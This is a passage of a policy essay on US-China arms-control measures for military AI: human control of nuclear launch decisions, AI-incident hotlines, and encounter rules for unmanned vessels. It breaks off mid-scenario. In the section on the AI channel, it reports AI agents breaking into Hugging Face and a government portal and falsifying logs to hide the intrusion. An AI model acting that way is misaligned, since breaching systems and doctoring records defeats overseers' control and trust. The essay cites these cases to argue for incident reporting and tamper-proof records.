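The disagreement could be serious even over nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao argues in his comment on Sisson's model that nuclear command needs a human either in the loop or on the loop. An American negotiator might accept only a human in the loop, because a launch system that a human can only veto could fire by itself if it lost contact with that person.

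Sun would also gradually let some intelligence and logistics systems operate without constant human control, provided people can check that the systems are reliable and trace what they did. That is reasonable for software that schedules fuel deliveries. But missile warning is also a form of intelligence, so he would need to make an exception for any system that supplies evidence of a nuclear attack.

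The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began by writing parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Parallel definitions reveal disagreements, but settling those disagreements will also take more knowledge of how militaries use AI. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* lists the definition of meaningful human control in practice among the subjects that need more research.

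A useful definition would describe what the person must be able to do. For a nuclear warning, it could require that the officer:

- knows which parts of the assessment came from AI
- can look at satellite and radar data that the same AI has not combined
- has enough time to question the assessment
- can report that the evidence is unclear without being punished for it

Officials could discuss these requirements without revealing how their software works. The requirements would also address automation bias better than a rule that someone must press a button.

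#### A list of excluded functions

Definitions will always leave doubtful cases, so the two governments could also list functions that AI may not perform. Jiang proposes a red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, which would restate the Lima statement as a prohibition. Sun wants the United States, China and other leading powers to agree on categories of military AI to prohibit.

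For nuclear command, a longer list might bar AI from declaring an attack without an officer's confirmation, writing or altering a launch order, or receiving launch authority when communications fail. It might also bar a military from using the same model for two sensors that are supposed to check each other. It could still allow AI to predict repairs and run training simulators.

A list of banned AI functions is easier for an officer to follow than a general principle, but technology can make it outdated. A ban on AI "declaring" an attack would do little if a program displayed a 97% probability in red and the officer had ten seconds to respond. The parties would need to review the list regularly and agree that an unlisted function is not necessarily safe.

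#### A minimum time for decisions

A leader who has only two minutes has less control than one who has an hour. In the timeline above, the time available is the missile's flight time minus the time needed for warning and advice and the time needed to send and carry out the order:

30 − 10 − 8 = 12 minutes

If AI halved the time needed for warning and advice, the leader would have 17 minutes instead of 12. But AI could also make a dangerously hurried decision possible if a nearby submarine fired a missile that would arrive in 15 minutes. Without AI, the leader would have 15 − 10 − 8 = −3 minutes. The country could not launch before the missile landed, so its leader would have to wait and find out whether the attack was real. With AI, the leader would have two minutes in which to launch.

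Neither government could guarantee its leader a fixed number of minutes, because the attacker determines how long the missile takes. But each could promise not to plan for launches that would leave less than, say, ten minutes for the decision. That would rule out launching before impact in the submarine case. A military that feared for its missiles might refuse, since an enemy would learn from the rule which kind of attack to prepare.

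Submarines and mobile launchers make such a promise easier to accept because they can survive an attack, so a leader does not have to launch on a warning. China's policy of no first use does not necessarily rule out launching on a warning, because China could say that a launch after a warning, but before the enemy's missiles land, still counts as retaliation.

#### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

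A leader cannot control nuclear weapons if an enemy has cut or corrupted the communications that carry information and orders. In his comment on Sisson's model, Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, suggests that the United States and China add to the Lima statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Sisson and Jiang make similar but less restrictive proposals. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, Jiang wants to prohibit AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and also to protect energy, finance and healthcare.

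| Operation against the other side's NC3 | Kahl | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks without a human order | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An officer orders an attack that uses AI | Prohibited | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Human hackers attack without AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI spies on the system without disrupting it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

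All three versions would help with an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Sisson's and Jiang's would do less about deliberate attacks, because a Chinese commander whose launch orders no longer got through would be little reassured to know that an American officer had approved the operation. Kahl's would prohibit that attack only if the Americans used AI, even though the effect on the Chinese commander would be the same without it.

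A ban on interfering with NC3 by any method would match the danger more closely, but it would also restrict conventional military operations more. In a war over Taiwan, each side would want to disrupt the other's conventional forces, and a strict ban might protect the satellites and links that those forces share with nuclear ones. A government could even put conventional communications on a nuclear satellite to shield them. Chinese strategists already see this mixing of functions as a risk, and Jiang reports that they remain concerned about how emerging technologies entangle different military domains.

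Spying on nuclear command networks would be the hardest case. Each country wants to know whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack, and what it learns may calm a crisis. But an intruder who can read a command network may also be able to disable it, and the country that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the network. The governments might begin by banning disruption of these networks in peacetime, when they have little military reason to risk it.

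### Russia and the three-power declaration

Russia does not appear to have matched the promise China made in Lima. Its nuclear doctrine, revised by Putin in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. That implies human control of the final order but does not address AI in warning or planning. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has taken the view that each state should decide what form human control takes. Under that view, it could make the Lima promise and still keep Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system.

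A 2025 General Assembly resolution called on nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies confirming that humans would control nuclear command systems that used AI. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had made much the same promise in 2022, so it evidently wasn't voting for automatic launch. Both governments dislike having states without nuclear weapons supervise their nuclear policy. Russia's vote is therefore weak evidence of what it might accept in talks with the United States and China alone.

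The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued on 19 November 2026 could provide a place for those talks. In the text published by Xinhua, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This commitment does not mention AI, but false warnings and attacks on command systems are nuclear risks, so any of the three could put AI on the agenda.

They have little obligation to do so. Putin acknowledged after the summit that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament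 diplomacy".

The easiest first step would be for Russia to repeat the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would add a third nuclear power without requiring China to join negotiations on warhead numbers. Russia also has a practical interest in how China handles nuclear warnings. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, and a flaw shared by the two countries' systems could mislead both. They might find it easier to discuss that with each other than with Washington.

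### Whether the pledge is worth having

The obvious criticism of the human-control pledge is that the United States and China gave up little by making it in Lima, since no leader is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. Other governments also cannot see inside a command centre to check who decides. Sun accepts much of this criticism and argues that a state must be able to show that its human control is real, not just claim to have it.

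Governments can find it easier to accept limits on a technology while it is new and they have little to give up. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because no army yet depended on them. A military that had already built its war plans around automatic retaliation would find it much harder to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima statement also gives officers and officials inside each government something to cite against proposals for more automation, although they may lose the argument.

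The difficulty of checking also matters less for one type of violation. A government that wanted to frighten a rival with automatic retaliation would have to tell the rival about it, which would reveal that it had broken the pledge. A government that automated retaliation because it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack would have less reason to announce it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War.

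Xiao Qian of Tsinghua makes a political argument for the pledge in her comment on Sisson's model. She calls the understanding between Biden and Xi a valuable precedent because it showed that the two countries could agree on a matter of survival despite their security rivalry. Her argument has some support, since Trump and Xi returned to the subject even though Trump had discarded much of Biden's AI policy.

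The Lima statement has been less successful at producing expert talks. Eighteen months after Lima, CNAS was still calling for working-level discussions on AI in nuclear operations. The Shenzhen understanding covers more military decisions than the Lima statement but has no agreed wording, so officials have even less to work from. They could begin by publishing a sentence, in English and Chinese, that states what Trump and Xi agreed.

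## Hotlines and notification of AI incidents

If a military AI system does something that no human ordered, the government responsible has to reach its rival quickly and persuade it that the act was an accident. It could use a hotline, which connects leaders or senior officials in a crisis, or a notification centre, whose staff exchange messages day and night, mostly about routine matters such as missile tests.

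For a message to do any good, the two governments need:

- a rule on which events call for a message, because an official who has to decide alone may wait to avoid embarrassment
- staff on duty at both ends who can read the message and know whom to wake
- a way to prove that the message came from the other government
- a quick route from those staff to whoever is deciding how to respond
- a reason for the receiver to believe the message, ideally facts that the receiver can check

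### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Kennedy's and Khrushchev's letters took hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline set up in 1963 used teleprinters, not telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Operators sent test messages every hour.

The clearest example of the hotline's value comes from the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet officers would not mistake the flights for an American intervention. The two governments also had the hotline during the war of 1973, but they still came close to a confrontation when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to the Middle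 East and the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine messages. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry, as War on the Rocks notes. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other before it tests a long-range missile. These exchanges also regularly show both sides that the equipment works and that somebody is reading the messages.

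In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to crises involving information technology, such as cyberattacks. President Obama warned Putin on 31 October 2016 about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks describes this as a use of the hotline, although according to press reports at the time the message was sent over the centres' cyber link. Russia denied interfering. The message got through, but both governments have more reason to cooperate after an accident than when one is warning the other to stop a deliberate operation.

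Some of these lines still worked after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2024 Russia used the nuclear risk reduction channel to give the United States brief notice before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, although the Kremlin's spokesman had said a day earlier that the secure line between the two presidents was not in use. New START's expiry in February 2026 ended the notifications that the treaty required but not the 1988 agreement on missile launches. It is unclear whether either side still staffs the cyber links set up in 2013.

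### The military lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline for their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries a decade later. China has been much more willing than Russia to suspend contact in protest, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore the military hotline, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post. Talks on safety at sea and in the air did not resume until April 2024.

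Contacts between the United States and China improved in 2026. In August the commander of American forces in the Pacific met the Chinese general responsible for the area around Taiwan, the first such in-person meeting in two years. In September China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information, but gave no details of any agreement.

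UA.News calls the November meeting the first of the crisis communication working group, while Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, calls it the fourth. The Chinese count is more plausible, because in 2020 the Pentagon announced a first meeting of a group with nearly the same name. UA.News also calls the November meeting the first since the September announcement, which may explain the confusion. Neither account mentions AI.

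### The AI dialogue

The Biden administration held one official meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the talks drifted into politics and trade because of this mismatch. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House official, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two governments had not agreed on an agenda or goals.

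The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua continued. R. David Edelman, one of its American participants, says it rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that governments can disown the results. Hass describes its progress as uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. The dialogue can help design a channel, but its members have no authority to send a warning on behalf of a government.

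Official interest revived after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. When Trump and Xi agreed in May to open an official dialogue, Bessent said it would include a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim is narrower than preventing a war between the two states.

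Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. The Chinese account of the same day, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence and did not mention a mechanism.

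Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a "communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). A channel was easier for him to accept than a rule because it does not restrict any American company or weapon.

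#### What the channel is for

Break-ins by AI agents gave the United States and China a concrete reason to talk. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA presents both incidents as examples of the danger that led to the talks, and Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the planned hotline was meant to address risks such as runaway agents. Neither incident involved China, but similar agents could enter a Chinese network just as easily.

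The published terms leave unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The American government refers simply to "SI" incidents and the Chinese government to "AI" incidents. A treasury secretary and a vice premier for economic affairs negotiated the channel, and public discussion has mostly been about companies' models, which suggests that civilian models are the priority. An incident in which an American military AI agent entered a Chinese network would fit the agreement's wording, but the Pentagon might refuse to discuss it through a channel designed for commercial accidents.

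InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, pointed out that the governments announced the channel without saying when it would start, which incidents would justify its use or what information they would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

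Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more messages, and staff who receive hundreds of minor reports could overlook an important one. Under Chan's, an agent could enter a nuclear command network and go unreported because it hadn't damaged anything.

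Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about. Triolo argues that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel. A military would need a similar internal rule, because the unit that runs a faulty system has the most to lose by reporting the fault.

Chinese officials apparently wanted to settle some of these points in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese side of the talks. It lists as open questions which events a government must report, how quickly, what it must share and what happens if it fails to do so. It also argues that the reports would build a record from which both countries could learn how AI fails. The Trump administration may not want penalties for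 failing to report, because they would make the channel more than a voluntary measure.

#### Did the November meeting take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI exchange they had promised by November, because these reports only describe plans for it. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month.

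Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details of them and did not say when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Talks between leaders can give officials permission to set up a hotline, but the officials still have to agree on who will answer it.

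It may have been right for the talks to start small. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to remain a regular exchange of technical practices between experts, with no bargaining over limits. Each side would tell the other how it tests and contains its models, and might promise to make contact between meetings if something urgent happened. That would avoid a repeat of Geneva, but it would leave out the military systems most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

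### The first hour of an incident

In a hypothetical case, hackers from a third country break into a server in China and use it to attack an American military network. An AI tool that defends the network traces the attack and disables the server. American commanders had allowed the tool to do this without asking them, because hackers can move to another machine within seconds. Nobody on the American side knows that the server also carries data from two of China's missile-warning radars to a command centre.

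The table follows the decisions that people then make. In the second version, both militaries have duty officers connected by a working channel.

| Minutes after the strike | Decision | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A Chinese warning officer decides whether to report a fault or an attack | Reports a possible attack | The same |
| 10 | A Chinese commander decides whether to protect the missiles | Orders mobile launchers to prepare to leave their bases | The same |
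| 15 | An American officer sees what the tool did and decides whether to stop it | Stops it | The same |
| 20 | The American officer decides whether to tell China | Asks superiors, who debate what to admit | Sends a standard notice |
| 25 | A Chinese duty officer decides what to do with the notice | Has received nothing | Confirms that it is genuine and calls the warning centre |
| 35 | The Chinese commander decides whether to disperse the launchers | Sends them out | Keeps them ready in their bases while engineers check the notice |
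| 45 | An American commander decides whether to raise the alert level | Sees the launchers moving and raises it | Sees no unusual movement and leaves it unchanged |
| 55 | Chinese leaders decide whether to retaliate | Approve a cyberattack on an American command network | Demand an explanation from the American president |

The channel makes no difference for the first 15 minutes, because the Americans do not yet know they have anything to report. China needs another route for its radar data during that time, and the channel cannot replace one. The channel changes the later decisions because the American notice reaches the Chinese commander before the launchers move. Once the launchers have left their bases, American commanders have their own reason to worry, and admitting that the first strike was an accident would no longer settle the matter.

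The notice could be short and would not need to reveal how the tool works. It might give the server's address and the time of the strike, state that an American system had disabled the server without a specific order, confirm that the system had stopped, and name an officer to contact. Chinese engineers could check the address and time against their own records, find the hackers' traces on the server and see whether the attacks had ended. Other Chinese sensors could show whether any missiles were on their way.

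The case also shows why harm is a poor trigger for notification. The American officer sees only that the tool has disabled a foreign computer, which seems minor. China knows how serious the loss is but would hesitate to say so, because doing so would reveal to the Americans where its warning data travels. A better rule would require a notice whenever an automated military system disrupts a computer in the other country without a specific human order. The officer could apply this rule without knowing what the computer was used for.

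If the Americans took an hour to notice the strike, China could use the channel first and ask whether an American system had disabled the server. The question would prompt the Americans to check the tool, and China could ask it without mentioning the radars.

Under the arrangements announced so far, an American cyber officer might have no direct way to send the notice. The AI channel grew out of trade talks, while the defence working group deals with military crises and has not publicly taken up AI. The two governments could have military duty officers handle the first message and inform the AI channel afterwards. Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. But the leaders should not be the first point of contact, because engineers would need to check the server's address before the Chinese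 president could do much with it.

### Why a message might fail

#### Nobody answers

China has a record of not answering American calls during crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador tried for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

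One explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to speak before the leadership settles on a position. Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure. Some Chinese experts add that reliable hotlines would encourage the United States to send more ships and aircraft close to China, because a clash would seem less likely to escalate.

A written notice avoids part of the first problem because a duty officer can acknowledge it without expressing a view and pass it to engineers, even if no general is willing to talk. In September 2024, China gave the United States some advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific, which shows that it can use this kind of communication. Regular test messages would reveal before a crisis if no one was staffing the line. The planned memorandum could also commit both sides to keep sending technical notices when they suspend political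 contacts.

That commitment is voluntary, so China could break it. An acknowledgement also proves only that the message arrived, not that the commander has seen it. United Daily News reports that officials were preparing the next meeting within the framework for trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI channel.

#### The message is a lie

How far the receiver should believe that an attack was an accident depends on whether a liar would send the same message. Suppose China initially thinks that the strike on its server is equally likely to have been an accident or an attack. With invented figures, the message would change that estimate as follows:

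| | Sent after an accident | Sent after a deliberate attack | Chance of an accident if the message arrives | Chance of an accident if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple assurance | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A notice with facts China can check | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, 100 such incidents would include 50 accidents and 50 attacks. A message would follow 45 of the accidents and 30 of the attacks, so 45 of the 75 messages, or 60%, would follow an accident. A bare assurance therefore raises the probability of an accident only slightly, from 50% to 60%. The detailed notice raises it much more because an attacker would find such a notice harder to send. The attacker would have to stop the attack and give China evidence that might expose the lie.

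The last column shows a drawback of having a good channel. Once both sides expect an honest government to use it, a government that stays silent looks guilty. A government that had not yet noticed its own accident would therefore be in more danger than if no channel existed. It could reduce this danger by answering enquiries quickly, even if only to say that it was investigating.

Detailed records shared as evidence could show an enemy how a military defends its networks, and Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government could also pass on a false account in good faith if it relied on an AI agent's own logs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs of their activity. Militaries would therefore need to keep records that their AI systems cannot change.

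Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls a hotline a step in the right direction but says it remains unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An incident would be even harder to explain during a war scare. If China initially thought an attack was nine times as likely as an accident, the detailed notice would raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 10% to only 50%.

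#### The caller is an impostor

AI can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. In 2025 someone used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to several foreign ministers. A general who received such a message during a crisis might act on a false threat or reassurance.

To guard against impersonation, duty centres should not treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. They can instead use encrypted text over dedicated equipment and single-use secret codes exchanged in advance. If a leader calls unexpectedly, the other side can hang up and call back on the established line. The 1963 hotline already relied on encrypted text, so its design suits this problem well.

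These methods identify only the equipment that sent a message, so a hacker inside the centre or an official acting without permission could still send a false notice. If a message might change the alert level of nuclear forces, the receiver could ask for confirmation through a second channel with different staff and equipment. That would take several minutes, which a commander might not have if other sensors also appeared to show an attack.

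#### Russia is not on the line

In the hypothetical case, the hackers came from a third country. If they were Russian, the United States and China could not use their bilateral channel to find out whether Moscow had sent them. Global Times reported that Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms at the Shenzhen summit with Trump and Putin, but the three leaders did not announce a shared hotline.

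The three governments may not need a shared three-way channel at first. Washington and Moscow could resume using their risk reduction centres to communicate about cyber incidents, and Russia and China already have an agreement to notify each other of missile launches. If each pair used the same short form to report AI incidents, a government could send the same notice to both of the others.

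## Rules for encounters between unmanned systems, and shared testing standards

Hotlines help governments after an incident, while rules of conduct can make incidents rarer. The American and Soviet navies kept such rules in force through some of the worst years of the Cold War. In the late 1960s, their ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

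### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The agreement covers naval ships and military aircraft outside territorial waters. It does not limit the size of either fleet, but tells commanders how to behave near the other side:

- Follow the international collision rules and stay out of the other side's formations.
- Keep a safe distance when watching its ships.
- Use agreed signals to show intended manoeuvres.
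- Do not aim weapons at its ships or aircraft, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
- Give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol of 1973 added a ban on mock attacks against non-military ships. The agreement does not define a safe distance in metres.

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, sets out the procedure for complaints. The ship reports at once by message, so that the Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché. Within 15 working days, the ship sends a full report with a timeline, charts and, ideally, video, which the Navy considers by far the most convincing evidence. The two navies then discuss the cases at an annual review, leaving formal protests to diplomats so that the officers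 can talk about seamanship.

The review went ahead in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, despite a series of incidents at sea. The United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser replied that the review was the place to seek redress, and that a delay might let Moscow claim a breach and demand new negotiations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

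John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the United States raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. These judgements come from the navy that ran the agreement, not from independent counts, and better relations in the 1970s would probably have reduced incidents anyway. But relations had soured again by the time Lehman spoke, so the earlier improvement cannot easily explain the whole decline.

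Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, concludes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not end. The Incidents at Sea agreement can still be used with Russia, and the US Navy reissued its instructions to commanders in *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021).

### The rules between the United States and China

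In 1998 the two defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of State, 1998), which provides for talks but sets no rules of its own. It calls for an annual meeting led by an admiral or general, expert working groups, and special meetings when both sides want them. The details stay confidential. Either side can leave with three months' notice.

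The 1998 agreement also lacked signals for ships to use. In 2014 both navies adopted a regional Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which provides safety procedures, basic communications plans and manoeuvring instructions (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, notes that navies are not obliged to follow it.

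That November the United States and China signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. The ship rules discourage mock attacks in much the same words as the 1972 agreement. The air rules apply only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) noted. A pilot ordered to drive an American aircraft away could fly dangerously and still comply with that wording.

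An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives several reasons why these rules have held up less well than the US-Soviet ones. China claims more control over the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast than the United States accepts, so the two sides disagree about whether American ships should be there. Both also publicise incidents, whereas the American and Soviet navies kept theirs quiet. A Soviet admiral once admitted that his pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him, which a Chinese admiral would find hard to do after a video of the incident had spread around the world. Some dangerous flying may also be deliberate, and better signals would not prevent it. The American admiral Samuel Paparo has said he believes Chinese forces were told to be more aggressive.

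The 2026 talks included a working group meeting in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, and a second working group meeting and the annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to Global Times, the two militaries reviewed how each had applied the 2014 rules over the year and agreed on topics for 2027. The Chinese account does not list those topics or mention unmanned systems.

### When nobody is aboard

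In December 2016 an American survey ship, the USNS Bowditch, was recovering two underwater gliders off the Philippines. These are slow, unarmed drones that collect data such as the temperature and saltiness of the sea. A Chinese navy ship lowered a small boat and took one of the gliders. The Americans demanded it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and returned the glider five days later.

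A ban on mock attacks does not stop a sailor from lifting the other side's vessel out of the water. The glider's legal status was also doubtful. Under the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958), a warship needs a commanding officer and a crew under naval discipline. Other government ships also have immunity if the government uses them only for non-commercial service, but the convention does not settle whether a small drone is a ship. According to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, the US Navy still has to settle this question even for surface craft.

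In the second case, on 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered airspace that Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon released video from the drone's camera.

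The collision happened even though the 1972 agreement already required pilots to take the greatest care when approaching the other side's aircraft. Shugart doubts that any measure of this kind would have prevented it, because a state can break an agreement if it wants to. Harassing the drone put no American life at risk, which lowered the stakes for the Russian pilots and allowed the United States to limit its response to a protest and a video.

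Other rules also depend on people being there:

| Existing rule or practice | What it takes for granted | The difficulty without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Signal intended manoeuvres | Someone on the other ship sees the flags or hears the radio | Software has to recognise the signal or pass it to an operator |
| Do not aim weapons | The weapon can turn separately from the ship | An attack drone aims by flying towards something |
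| Aircrew should avoid rude language and gestures | There is an aircrew | The rule has no purpose |
| Punish an officer who breaks the rules | A person chose the manoeuvre | Engineers have to find out why the software chose it |

The last row is partly an advantage, because a navy that finds the fault can correct it in every boat at once. Even the ordinary collision rules fit unmanned boats badly. The U.S. Navy warned other mariners in *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008) that four of its unmanned boats could not fully comply with them.

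### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They argue that states should make rules about behaviour, because a foreign navy can see what a drone does but cannot inspect its software. Their outline includes markings, areas closed to autonomous systems, notice of deployments in disputed areas, military consultations and restraint in opening fire. It does not include distances, recovery or exercises, which a working agreement would also have to cover.

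Drones could carry special paint or lights, or broadcast a radio message, so that other crews know what they are looking at. Horowitz and Scharre would like this marking to show how autonomous the system is, but they admit that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define and that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. Shugart adds that an observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer is steering. A simpler marking that means "nobody aboard" would avoid both problems. Underwater drones and small aircraft that depend on staying hidden would probably have to be exempt.

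Drones would signal what they are about to do and how to reach the people responsible for them. Shugart recommends agreed radio frequencies and a way to show that a drone's operators have lost control of it. He also recommends that each side promise not to disrupt the control links of unmanned craft or blind the sensors they use to avoid collisions. That promise would have covered dumping fuel on the Reaper if the fuel obscured the drone's camera.

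A keep-out distance has to allow for the time a vessel takes to react. At 20 knots a boat covers about 10 metres a second. If it needs 200 metres to stop and its software reacts in five seconds, it stops within 250 metres. If it waits a minute for an operator on shore, it needs 800 metres, and two such boats approaching head-on need 1,600. A one-kilometre rule would therefore work only if navies let the software steer and brake by itself.

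Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires at it. If every country adopted this for its systems, none should fire first. But software could mistake a flare or a collision for gunfire and shoot back. Requiring an operator's approval for any use of weapons in peacetime would prevent that, though a boat that lost its link to the operator could not defend itself. That risk is easier to accept for an unmanned boat than for a destroyer, because the navy would lose only equipment.

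A recovery rule would set who may pick up a drone that has broken down. The finder could leave it alone and tell the owner, or move it if it endangered shipping and then return it unopened within a fixed time. Under such a rule, China could have taken the glider in 2016 only if it actually endangered shipping.

A notification rule would extend the three to five days' warning in the 1972 agreement to drone-swarm exercises. A navy would announce the area, the dates and the rough number of drones, and say whether they carried live weapons. Hundreds of drones taking off together look much like the start of an attack, and a rival's warning software may have no record of this happening in peacetime. But a navy could use an announced exercise as cover for a real attack, so a cautious rival would keep watching.

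#### Two boats meet

An American unmanned boat is surveying the seabed in the South China Sea when an armed Chinese one comes towards it. They are 5 kilometres apart and each is doing 20 knots, so they would collide in about four minutes. Under the rules just described, the encounter might go like this:

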